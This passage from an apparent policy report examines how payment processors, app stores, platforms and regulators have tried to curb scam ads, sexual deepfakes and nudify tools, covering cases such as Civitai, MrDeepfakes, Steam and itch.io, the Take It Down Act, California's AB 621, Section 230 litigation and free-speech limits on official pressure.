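Meta plans to verify more of its advertisers, though it has no general legal duty to do so. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and it wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026. EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* reports that the requirement may depend on where an ad runs, the advertiser's past violations, and how prone that type of ad is to scams. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* reports that Meta's stated reason for stopping at 90% is that the remaining revenue would come from low-risk businesses such as "local ice cream shops".

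The target is a share of revenue, and a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue was more than $16 billion, as much as its staff had projected from every kind of prohibited ad. The target's effect therefore depends on whether Meta correctly identifies low-risk advertisers. In Taiwan, verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones, and a consultancy that Meta hired to study China found people using AI to forge verification documents. In December 2026 the European Commission continued to list verification among the steps Meta should take, and criticised the company for not properly assessing scam ads with AI-generated public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

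### Who gains from a violator

Meta keeps most of what a scammer pays for an ad, and by its own lower estimate scams brought in at least $5 billion in 2024. Apple and Google earned at most about $35 million in commissions over several years from the nudify apps in the Tech Transparency Project's January test. Payment companies earn very little. Even if customers paid the whole estimated $36 million a year for nudify websites by card, an acquirer that kept 0.5% would earn $180,000, which is less than a single Mastercard fine.

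Card payments also separate revenue from rule-making, because a card network loses little income when it fines an acquirer. Meta, by contrast, earns money from ads, writes the ad rules and decides whether an ad breaks them, and its enforcement team worked within a revenue limit.

Platforms with the same source of income can still differ in how strictly they enforce their rules. Google also depends on advertising, but an internal Meta review of online forums where fraudsters trade advice concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. The consultancy's report on China also found that Google demanded thorough identity checks and that TikTok was "stricter" than Meta. Some of this evidence is scammers' opinion, but they have a financial stake in being right.

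Meta has tried a method similar to the card networks' with its Chinese agencies. It pays them a commission of roughly 10% on the ads they place, and in early 2025 it began to pay less to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Reuters found little sign that many agencies changed their behaviour. The penalty is much weaker than Mastercard's. An agency that places $1 million of scam ads can lose at most its $100,000 commission, while an acquirer can owe $200,000 over a merchant that earned it a few hundred dollars.

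## What happened when payment or hosting was cut off

An agency that places scam ads on Meta risks losing part of its commission, but payment companies and web hosts can stop serving a business altogether. They have done this to several large sites since 2020. Those cases are the best evidence on displacement, and they also show how much lawful material can disappear along with the harmful material.

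### Pornhub in December 2020

In early December 2020, a *New York Times* column described videos of rape and child sexual abuse on Pornhub, a free pornography site where anyone could upload. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to the site, according to *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, an article by the technology news outlet 404 Media. Four days later, Pornhub removed every video from an unverified uploader, which cut the number of videos on the site from more than 13 million to fewer than five million.

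Pornhub announced a ban on uploads from unverified users before the card networks left, so the column had some effect by itself. Pornhub mass-deleted old videos only after the networks left. Losing the cards probably caused the deletion, but the events are too close together to be sure.

Pornhub couldn't check millions of videos for consent in a weekend, so it chose which to delete by uploader. The deletion removed an unknown number of lawful amateur videos and would have missed any abusive video from a verified account.

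Pornhub survived. The card networks had changed what it carried, but most of its income came from advertising, and advertisers could still pay by Visa for another twenty months. In August 2022, after a court ruling, Visa suspended TrafficJunky, the company that sold Pornhub's ads. Visa's *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* states that Visa cards could no longer be used to buy advertising on Pornhub or its sister sites.

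### What people paid for on Civitai

Civitai, the largest US site for sharing AI image models, is a closer test because its business is synthetic media. Its users upload LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an open-weight image model to draw something new, such as a painting style or a particular person's face. They also generate images on the site and pay with a virtual currency called Buzz, which costs a dollar per thousand.

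Civitai's Bounties feature lets users offer Buzz to whoever best fulfils a request. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, made between October 2023 and January 2025. About 61% asked for a LoRA and 30% for an image. Nearly half were for adult content, and by September 2024 these made up the majority each week.

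The researchers found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, or 6.7% of the total. Women were the target in 290 of them, most often actresses. Only 24 of the 323 were classed as openly sexual, meaning that the example images were explicit or the text asked for explicit content. A request for a LoRA of an actress that came with ordinary publicity photos would not count as sexual, though the requester could then use the LoRA to make fake nudes at home. The count probably also missed some sexual requests. The researchers' language model refused very explicit images, so for requests with adult pictures it read only the title and description.

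Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people before it tightened its rules in 2025. It also put a notice on requests involving a real person, stating that only work-safe images were allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the safe deepfake requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones. All these requests came before the 2025 change, so they show how the site enforced its own rules without much outside pressure.

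### How Civitai lost its card payments

According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried narrower restrictions instead. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it.

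Civitai's card processor still cut the site off on 22 May 2025, a day earlier than announced. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) had told users to buy Buzz or an annual membership while they could. On the day of the cutoff, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, whether a celebrity or a private individual, even if the picture was innocuous. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the ban was required to continue talks with "specialist payment partners" and had to be completed that week.

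Payment companies therefore got the ban by offering the prospect of service. The old processor had no leverage once it had gone. Civitai said it had made the April changes just to open discussions with specialist processors, and it made the May change to keep those discussions going.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited new AI regulation in the United States and Europe, as well as payment pressure, as reasons for the ban. Three days earlier, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

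The concessions did not restore card payments on the main site. Civitai turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. PayPal's seizures seem to have caused a similar loss for the attack-for-hire service. The Buzz figure comes from a company with a grievance, and some regular customers may have stopped buying because they had stocked up in May or disliked the new rules. Even so, the loss of card payments probably caused most of the fall.

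Card payments returned in October 2025, through Stripe, on a separate version of Civitai that allows no adult content. Civitai credited its moderation system, which let compliance partners see how much control the company had over content. On the main site, users could no longer spend free Buzz on adult images. Civitai attributed this change to the processors' requirements and the abuse of free resources.

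Sogni's marketing page *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says that in April 2026 Civitai moved its full catalogue and adult community to another site that takes only cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor and has reason to emphasize this, but the split is consistent with what Civitai had been building. Civitai has not collapsed. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) lists new image models, search tools and creator services in the week to 20 November.

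Payment processors originally demanded that Civitai drop adult content. It still hosts that content, but for fewer paying users. The processors had more success with content depicting real people, at least in Civitai's rules. Ghosh and colleagues write that both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still appeared to be on the site in 2026, though they did not count them.

### Where the banned models went

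Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and some users copied them in that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort, with hundreds of people in one chat channel, to move them to Hugging Face, a general platform where researchers and companies share AI models.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. A reporter found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, using Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic's list of deleted models. Wagner and Cetinic are at the University of Zurich, and their study *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* draws on data from more than 230,000 Civitai models.

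About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face. That is a minimum for how many survived, since people could have posted copies elsewhere, and nobody can delete the files that others had already downloaded. A determined user could still get a model, but the ban made the models harder for newcomers to find, because the copies had generic names and did not show up when someone searched Hugging Face for an actress.

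The ban also removed models with lawful uses. 404 Media mentions two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire. Most of the others were of female celebrities, and 404 Media had reported that people used such models to make sexual deepfakes. Like a face-swap app, a model of a face has both lawful and harmful uses. Civitai could have tried to judge each model by how people used it, but it chose a rule it could apply in a week.

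Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions. Its content policy banned sexual content made without explicit consent, but not models of real people. A site that isn't known for pornography probably also attracts less attention from payment companies, which makes it an easier refuge than another adult site.

Tensor.Art, an obvious alternative to Civitai, soon came under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted models, tools and posts involving pornography or real celebrities, and blamed payment processors. Payment companies can limit the movement of restricted content to another site by applying similar rules there, as long as that site also depends on selling to its users.

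### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a "critical service provider" permanently ended its service, according to the site's closing notice. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and the president had indicated that he would sign it.

The site's operators did not name the provider, and nobody has confirmed that the law prompted the provider to leave. CBC News also identified a Canadian pharmacist that year as a key figure behind the site, so fear of exposure may have contributed to the shutdown. The spam study showed that sites can usually replace a lost host, which makes it more likely that the operators had other reasons to stop.

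Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. One is 4chan, and the other two are large forums for sexual images, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. For Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months without posting.

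### How a synthetic control works

A site's traffic changes for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. A synthetic control estimates what would have happened without the event, using a weighted mix of similar cases that the event should not have affected. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built theirs from other sections of the same websites, such as those for ordinary pornography.

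In an invented example, a site has a deepfake forum and two other forums, X and Y. The software finds the mix of X and Y that best matches the deepfake forum before the closure, in this case about half of each.

| Posts per week | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | After the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum X | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
| Forum Y | 200 | 200 | 200 | 210 |
| Forecast (half of X plus half of Y) | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
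| Deepfake forum | 155 | 155 | 175 | 230 |

After the closure the forecast is 180 posts and the real number is 230, so the estimated effect is 50 extra posts a week.

The gap might still be luck, so the researchers compare the forecast's errors before and after the event. In the example, the forecast missed by 5 posts a week before the event and by 50 afterwards. The method squares the errors, so the ratio is 2,500 to 25, or 100. The researchers then work out the same ratio for every other forum, pretending that the event had hit that forum and forecasting its posts from the remaining forums. If the deepfake forum has the largest ratio of 50 forums, luck alone would produce that about one time in 50, so p = 0.02.

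### What the forums did

| Site and section | Measure | Weekly gap from forecast | Rank of the ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
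| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Five of the seven measures rose well above the forecast. Posts tagged as fakes on Website B stayed close to the forecast, and posts tagged as celebrities fell below it by an amount that could be due to chance. The gap between actual and forecast posts on Website A was about half of that section's average weekly posts, and the gap on 4chan was about a third.

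People use the 4chan board to ask others for sexual images. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. The people in the photos were often described as girlfriends, wives, classmates or colleagues. With only ten boards to compare, the test could not produce a p-value below 0.100, so no result could have met the usual 0.05 standard.

The study is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not cause a large fall in sexual deepfakes on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused the rise.

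### Why the rise may not be displacement

The people who had posted on MrDeepfakes can't account for most of the increase on Website A. Earlier research counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes from 1,880 contributors, an average of about 134 posts a week over the site's seven years. Website A gained 737 posts a week and, over the 23 weeks, about 2,560 newly active contributors, more than MrDeepfakes had ever had. Some of these contributors may be the same people returning after a break, and MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last years than the average suggests. Former MrDeepfakes viewers may also have started to post on Website A.

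Better AI tools are an alternative explanation. The forecast relies on sections for ordinary pornography, which a new image generator would affect much less than it would a deepfake forum. In the invented example, the deepfake forum could have reached 230 posts because a good new tool came out that month.

The timing on Website A also points to other causes. Posting there began to diverge from the forecast in mid-March, seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the deadline for websites to complete a risk assessment under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, but the ratio for posts jumped from 79 to 635, so the data fit a change in March better. They suggest that users were anticipating the US law or reacting to the British one. The growth of AI tools would also fit the timing.

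On Website B, the clearest growth was in posts tagged as AI-generated, a label that also covers pictures of people who don't exist. The number of posts tagged as fakes, meaning images altered to look like someone else, did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro warn that users may have switched labels to avoid attention, so the growth in AI-generated posts could include deepfakes that would previously have been tagged as fakes.

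4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote. The forecast partly accounts for the outage because the other boards went down too, but the boards may have recovered at different speeds.

The researchers treat the House vote and the closure as a single event because they can't separate their effects. Civitai's ban on content depicting real people also fell within the period, and could have pushed some of its users towards the same forums.

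The study did not measure total activity either. It has no weekly data from MrDeepfakes, so it does not account for the activity lost when the site closed, and it counts only people who posted, not the far larger number who only looked. Casual viewers may well have been the ones who stopped. MrDeepfakes had been the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, while Website A shows its deepfake section only to people with an account. Website A has more than 2.7 million registered users, so a video there can still do a victim great harm, but people are less likely to come across it by chance.

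Other shutdowns offer some evidence that users move elsewhere. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two large US sites for sex advertising that closed in 2018, soon after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, ads and visitors had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction. Studies of forum bans have had more mixed results, and some found that activity and abuse fell on the platform that imposed the ban.

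Much of the activity on these three sites, like the 4chan requests that ISD found, involves no payment, so payment companies could do little about it.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the same payment companies came under pressure over fictional content. 404 Media reports that on 11 July Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, wrote to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment firms, asking them to stop processing payments for game stores that hosted games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, the largest store for computer games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" that might break the rules of its payment companies. On 23 July itch.io, a popular store for independent games, hid every game marked as adult from its search and browse pages.

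Steam removed about 500 games, according to GameGrin. Valve, which owns Steam, said in 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying its other games. Steam approves every game before sale, so it could choose which ones to drop. Itch.io couldn't be as selective because anyone can publish there, and it didn't trust the labels on its more than two million pages. It also said in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that a small company has little ability to push back.

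The blocking formula explains itch.io's decision. If PayPal left, itch.io could no longer pay many of its creators, whatever kind of games they made. The income from any one game is tiny compared with that loss, so under the formula even a very small chance that a game is a problem is enough reason to hide it. A store that can't tell which games are the problem will therefore hide all of them.

Itch.io's deindexing affected lawful games as well as the ones the campaign had complained about. ScreenHub's *itch.io has deindexed NSFW games due to pressure from payment providers* reports that some disappeared from search because they had the adult tag or dealt with difficult themes. At least one early report overstated the damage. PC Gamer corrected its story after itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, explained that the award-winning game *Consume Me* had been missing from search since 2018 for unrelated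 reasons (*Itch.io deindexes NSFW games*).

Itch.io began restoring free adult games on 31 July. Kotaku's *Mastercard Denies Pressuring Steam To Censor NSFW Games* (2025) describes this as a possible sign that protests had worked, since players had been flooding the card companies with calls. A simpler explanation is that free games involve no payments, so processors have less interest in them. Itch.io was still negotiating over paid games, and had stopped taking Stripe payments for adult content while it looked for other processors.

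Neither card network accepted responsibility. Along with the denial described earlier, Mastercard said it allows all lawful purchases. That seems to conflict with its rule 5.12.7, quoted by Kotaku, which also bars any sale that Mastercard decides, in its "sole discretion", may damage its reputation. Visa told customers by email that it makes no moral judgements on legal purchases. In the same email, quoted in Gamepressure's *How to contact Visa and Mastercard if you want to protest censorship*, Visa said it requires "enhanced safeguards" from banks whose legal merchants face a higher risk of illegal activity. The cheapest way for a bank to meet that requirement is to drop the merchant or ask it to drop the games.

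Collective Shout claimed victory. 404 Media asked the organisations that had signed Collective Shout's letter whether they had tried to verify its accusations against the stores, but they did not respond.

The episode did little for victims of sexual deepfakes. Steam's rules had already banned sexual images of real people, and itch.io already had zero tolerance for "sexualized real-life imagery". The new restrictions affected games with invented characters.

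Pressure from payment processors on fiction has continued since. In September 2026, the Japanese service pixivFANBOX, where fans pay artists by subscription, began suspending artists over sexual and violent fiction. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the company openly named its payment processors as the reason and that the suspensions included posts that were years old.

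## Laws, lawsuits and official pressure

Payment companies needed no court order to get Civitai, Steam and pixivFANBOX to change what they carried. Governments can punish people who publish synthetic media and make intermediaries stop serving them. Officials have also pressed payment companies and app stores by letter, sometimes when no statute supported the request.

### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act of 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act also punishes threats to publish, but not the making of an image, so a man who uses a nudify tool on a colleague's photo and shows nobody the result does not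 break it.

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies. According to the trade news site Payments Dive, this duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' posts or are designed to publish nonconsensual images. That includes Facebook and X but not card networks, and probably not a nudify tool that only returns a picture to its customer. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Act covers only one of their eleven kinds of technology, the channels that distribute the images.

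The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the 48-hour rule. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the week the rule took effect, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaints site. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two websites accused of publishing hundreds of thousands of fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

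The removal duty starts only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it. It may limit the damage, but it does little to the business that sold the image.

### What the state laws reach

Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that most punish individuals. Five deal with technology companies. California's and New York's cover websites that carry the images, and Tennessee's covers tools designed to make them. Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the provider of an image generator used to make them if it lacked reasonable safeguards. Texas's exempts some AI providers.

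The difference in wording between the Tennessee and Arkansas laws affects face-swap apps that put clothed people's faces on nude bodies. Nobody designed these apps for that purpose, so the Tennessee law probably wouldn't cover them, but an app with no filter could create liability in Arkansas.

Minnesota passed a sixth law in May 2026 that forbids owners of websites and apps from letting users nudify images. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and has no sympathy for nudify apps, thinks the law is so broad that xAI should win.

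Ding and colleagues' list leaves out a second California law, in force since 1 January 2026. That law matters most here because it can apply to companies that host a nudify tool or process its payments.

### California's 30-day notice

The law grew out of a lawsuit that San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, filed in August 2024 against the owners of 16 heavily used websites that made fake nudes. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some domain registrars helped take sites down. One company settled for $100,000 and agreed never to run such a site again.

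But Chiu could not use the same law against the companies that served the sites. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes Chiu's complaint that existing law let "enablers of bad actors" profit with impunity. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) fills that gap in four steps:

1. A person shown in a fake nude, or a public prosecutor, sends a company evidence that it is helping to keep a "deepfake pornography service" running.
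2. The notice names the service, describes what the company does for it and gives the sender's contact details.
3. The company has 30 days to take all necessary steps to stop. A court can extend the deadline if an investigation needs more time.
4. If the company does not stop, the law presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped to break the law.

A victim can then sue for between $1,500 and $50,000 without proving financial loss, or up to $250,000 if the company acted with malice. A public prosecutor can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 with malice.

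The penalty a public prosecutor can seek in California for a single violation is much smaller than Mastercard's $200,000 fine. If a $25,000 penalty were certain to follow a violation, the acquirer in the earlier example would be better off closing the merchant's account once the chance of guilt passed 50%. With Mastercard's fine, that threshold is about 9%. If a court counted every image or sale as a violation, the California penalty could easily exceed Mastercard's.

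Payment companies often don't know what a merchant sells, and a victim's emailed notice also stops them from using that common excuse. But someone still has to work out which company is processing the payments, and front shops make that difficult.

The largest gap is in the definition of a deepfake pornography service, which covers only services whose "primary purpose" is to create sexual images. A website that offers to undress any woman clearly qualifies, but a face-swap app that people mostly use for jokes probably doesn't, even if it has no filter. A notice about such an app may not create the presumption, in which case a plaintiff would have to prove by other means that the company knowingly or recklessly helped.

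### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

On 16 July 2026 Chiu's office invoked the law in cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 such apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google Play. TechSpot reports that most were advertised as face-swapping tools, but investigators found they could produce explicit images. The office accused the stores of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, processing their payments and keeping a share.

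The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply. Chiu wanted them to remove the apps, stop processing payments for the developers, and check regularly for replacements. Google said it had removed all five of its apps. Apple said it had removed three apps, was closing their developers' accounts, and had told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed from the store.

Chiu got most of what the letters asked for on the named apps without going to court. The demand for regular checks is more important, but compliance with it is harder to verify. The Tech Transparency Project's teenage test accounts still reached 135 apps that autumn.

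Nobody seems to have sued the stores after the letters. On 3 December, Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, was still urging state attorneys general to hold Apple and Google accountable. Sherman, who works for the feminist campaign group UltraViolet, mistakes the $3.9 billion that customers had spent on all the apps in that autumn test for Apple's and Google's own revenue.

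### Is taking a commission the same as publishing?

California's law doesn't apply to conduct that Section 230 protects. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content supplied by someone else, and courts have often applied it to app stores. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), Chiu hopes to get around this protection by arguing that even if hosting an app is publishing, a store that keeps $3 of a customer's $10 payment is also acting as a payment company. Under this argument, if the sale is illegal, the store is liable for its part in it.

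Courts have considered this theory in lawsuits that users brought against Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style gambling games. The games sell virtual chips that players can't turn back into money. On 30 September 2025, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them, according to Reuters' *Apple, Google, Meta must face lawsuits over casino-style gambling apps* (2025).

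Davila still dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because most states' laws on recovering gambling losses don't apply to the technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025). All the California claims failed, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California Says No Dice* (2025). So even if Section 230 doesn't apply, a plaintiff needs a law that makes the intermediary liable. California now has such a law for sexual deepfakes.

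The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Apple (2026) argued in its opening brief that "payment processing" is just a label for the publishing business, since a traditional publisher also collects the money for a book, keeps a share and sends the rest to the author. Apple added that it can't know whether a payment is lawful without examining the app, and that the claim depends on content because the same payment system would be legal if the customer were buying a newspaper subscription.

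EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed by a US privacy group in support of the users, argues that Congress passed Section 230 to solve a narrow problem. The Prodigy ruling had left online services to choose between removing everything unlawful, removing nothing, and closing to users' posts. EPIC reads Section 230 as applying only when a legal duty forces a company to monitor and remove content and arises from the company's role as a publisher. On that reading, Section 230 would not block a duty not to process illegal payments, because an app store could meet it by leaving a game up and refusing to sell the game's chips.

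Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions offer some support to each side. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019) the court let a city penalise rental websites for taking bookings on unlicensed homes, because the websites could leave the listings up and refuse the bookings. That reasoning is very close to the commission theory. But in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) the court applied Section 230 to a company that processed payments for adult websites, though the parties argued little about whether taking payments was publishing.

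EPIC seems to have the better reading of *HomeAway*, but Apple is right that a store would have to inspect apps to know which payments to refuse. The stores already inspect apps, and their rules ban nudify apps. Inspection would be much harder for a card network, which doesn't have the app.

The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) noted that the Ninth Circuit had sent an earlier appeal back without deciding the question. A ruling would influence a San Francisco lawsuit but not settle it. Chiu's earlier suit was in state court, and California's courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on federal law.

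In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Writing for EFF, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will push platforms into long and expensive cases. The casino companies could appeal early only because Davila gave permission. In September a federal judge used Section 230 to dismiss a claim that Google had falsely advertised its store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scam apps, though the plaintiffs could try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). So lawsuits that don't rely on the commission can still be dismissed at the start.

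The commission theory wouldn't apply to a free nudify app funded by advertising, because such an app pays the store no commission on subscriptions.

### Britain's court orders

Section 230 doesn't limit regulators outside the United States. Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If the service keeps breaking the rules, Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order, which requires companies such as payment processors, ad suppliers and search engines to stop supporting it. A stronger access restriction order can require internet providers and app stores to block the service.

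The court must find that the service is still breaking the law and that the order is proportionate to the risk of harm. It must also consider the rights of everyone affected, including the payment company and the service's lawful users. An order can target a foreign operator that ignores its fines, as long as the operator depends on companies that British courts can reach.

In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, a nudify company that San Francisco had also sued, £50,000 for lacking proper age checks to keep children away from pornography, not for making fake nudes. The age rules let Ofcom act quickly, but a nudify site could satisfy them and keep selling fake nudes of adults to adults. Britain has separately made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

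### The EU's duties on large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and both big app stores. They must assess every year how their services could spread illegal content or harm users, and reduce those risks. Possible measures listed in the Act include prominently marking realistic deepfakes. Platforms must also keep the ad archives that researchers used to count nudify ads. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

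The European Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's ad archive was too slow and incomplete for researchers to use properly to find scams, that its blue check marks were misleading, and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok to improve its own ad archive.

The Commission's case against Meta is about the scams themselves. Its December 2026 finding is preliminary, so Meta can still contest it or offer changes. The maximum fine, 6% of Meta's 2024 revenue, would be almost $10 billion. That is more than Meta's staff thought the company earned in a year from the riskier scam ads, but the fine on X gives little reason to expect one near the maximum.

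A planned EU regulation on payments could create a more regular cost. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that platforms would have to compensate banks that refund scam victims if the platforms had been told about the fraudulent content and had not removed it. Companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms would have to show that they have permission to sell them. In the blocking formula, the compensation rule raises a platform's loss from each fraud it knows about, but it also gives platforms an incentive not to look for fraud.

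The United States has nothing similar for scam ads. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on whether to extend its rule against impersonation scams to the way platforms' software optimises ads.

### Letters to payment companies

US officials have mostly approached payment companies by letter. On 22 August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published letters from 47 state and territory attorneys general to payment companies and search engines. In the letter to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, State Attorneys General (2025) asked the companies to describe how they find and cut off sellers of sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. They also wanted the companies to look for such sellers without waiting for complaints.

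Payments Dive asked the six companies for comment and reported a reply only from Mastercard, which said it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated cases that it saw or heard about. The statement described Mastercard's existing practice. The companies may have answered the attorneys general privately.

In January 2026 Visa faced a similar shareholder proposal, backed by the advocacy group Bowyer Research, to report on how its systems might help people sell AI-generated child abuse images and deepfake pornography, according to Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates*. Visa replied that its bans on illegal activity were enough. The article notes that a report on how Visa detects such payments would imply that Visa is responsible for looking for them, and that other payment companies would then face pressure to match it.

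In May 2026, UltraViolet (2026) and 53 other groups told the attorneys general that companies had ignored their requests, and asked for legal action against Apple and Google. The accusation is too sweeping, because both stores had already removed dozens of apps, and a few weeks later Mastercard's new rulebook covered AI-generated images and unauthorised likenesses for the first time. It is unclear whether the attorneys general influenced Mastercard's change.

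### The civil-liberties objection

A prosecutor who wants to close a website has to convince a judge that its content is illegal, and the owner can contest the case. If Visa drops the website, the owner has no free-speech claim against Visa, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. An official who persuades Visa to act can therefore get the same result without proving anything.

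A payment company that drops a site under official pressure loses only a small fee, so it has little reason to resist or to separate lawful from unlawful content. The site's owner may never learn that an official was involved. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks within days of its release of US diplomatic cables. PayPal cited a State Department letter that called the site's activities illegal, but no court had ruled on them.

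Stopping sexual deepfakes is a good cause, but payment companies that respond quickly to attorneys general on this issue could also respond to those who want to suppress abortion advice or political satire. Payment Expert adds that hosting companies and domain registrars could face similar pressure next.

The leading case on payment pressure is *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). Backpage was a classified-ads website with an adult section. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had earlier sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, demanding that they stop serving Backpage and mentioning the federal money-laundering law. Both companies stopped within days.

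The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered Dart to stop. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a public official may criticise a website but may not threaten its payment companies with legal consequences to shut it down. Some of the adult ads were for lawful services, and Dart had no authority to punish the card companies. The order bound only Dart, so Visa and Mastercard remained free to refuse Backpage. Federal prosecutors closed the site in 2018 with a criminal case.

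In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle to insurance. The National Rifle Association, the main US gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing someone else's speech. To tell the two apart, judges consider the wording and tone of what the official said, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the statement as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

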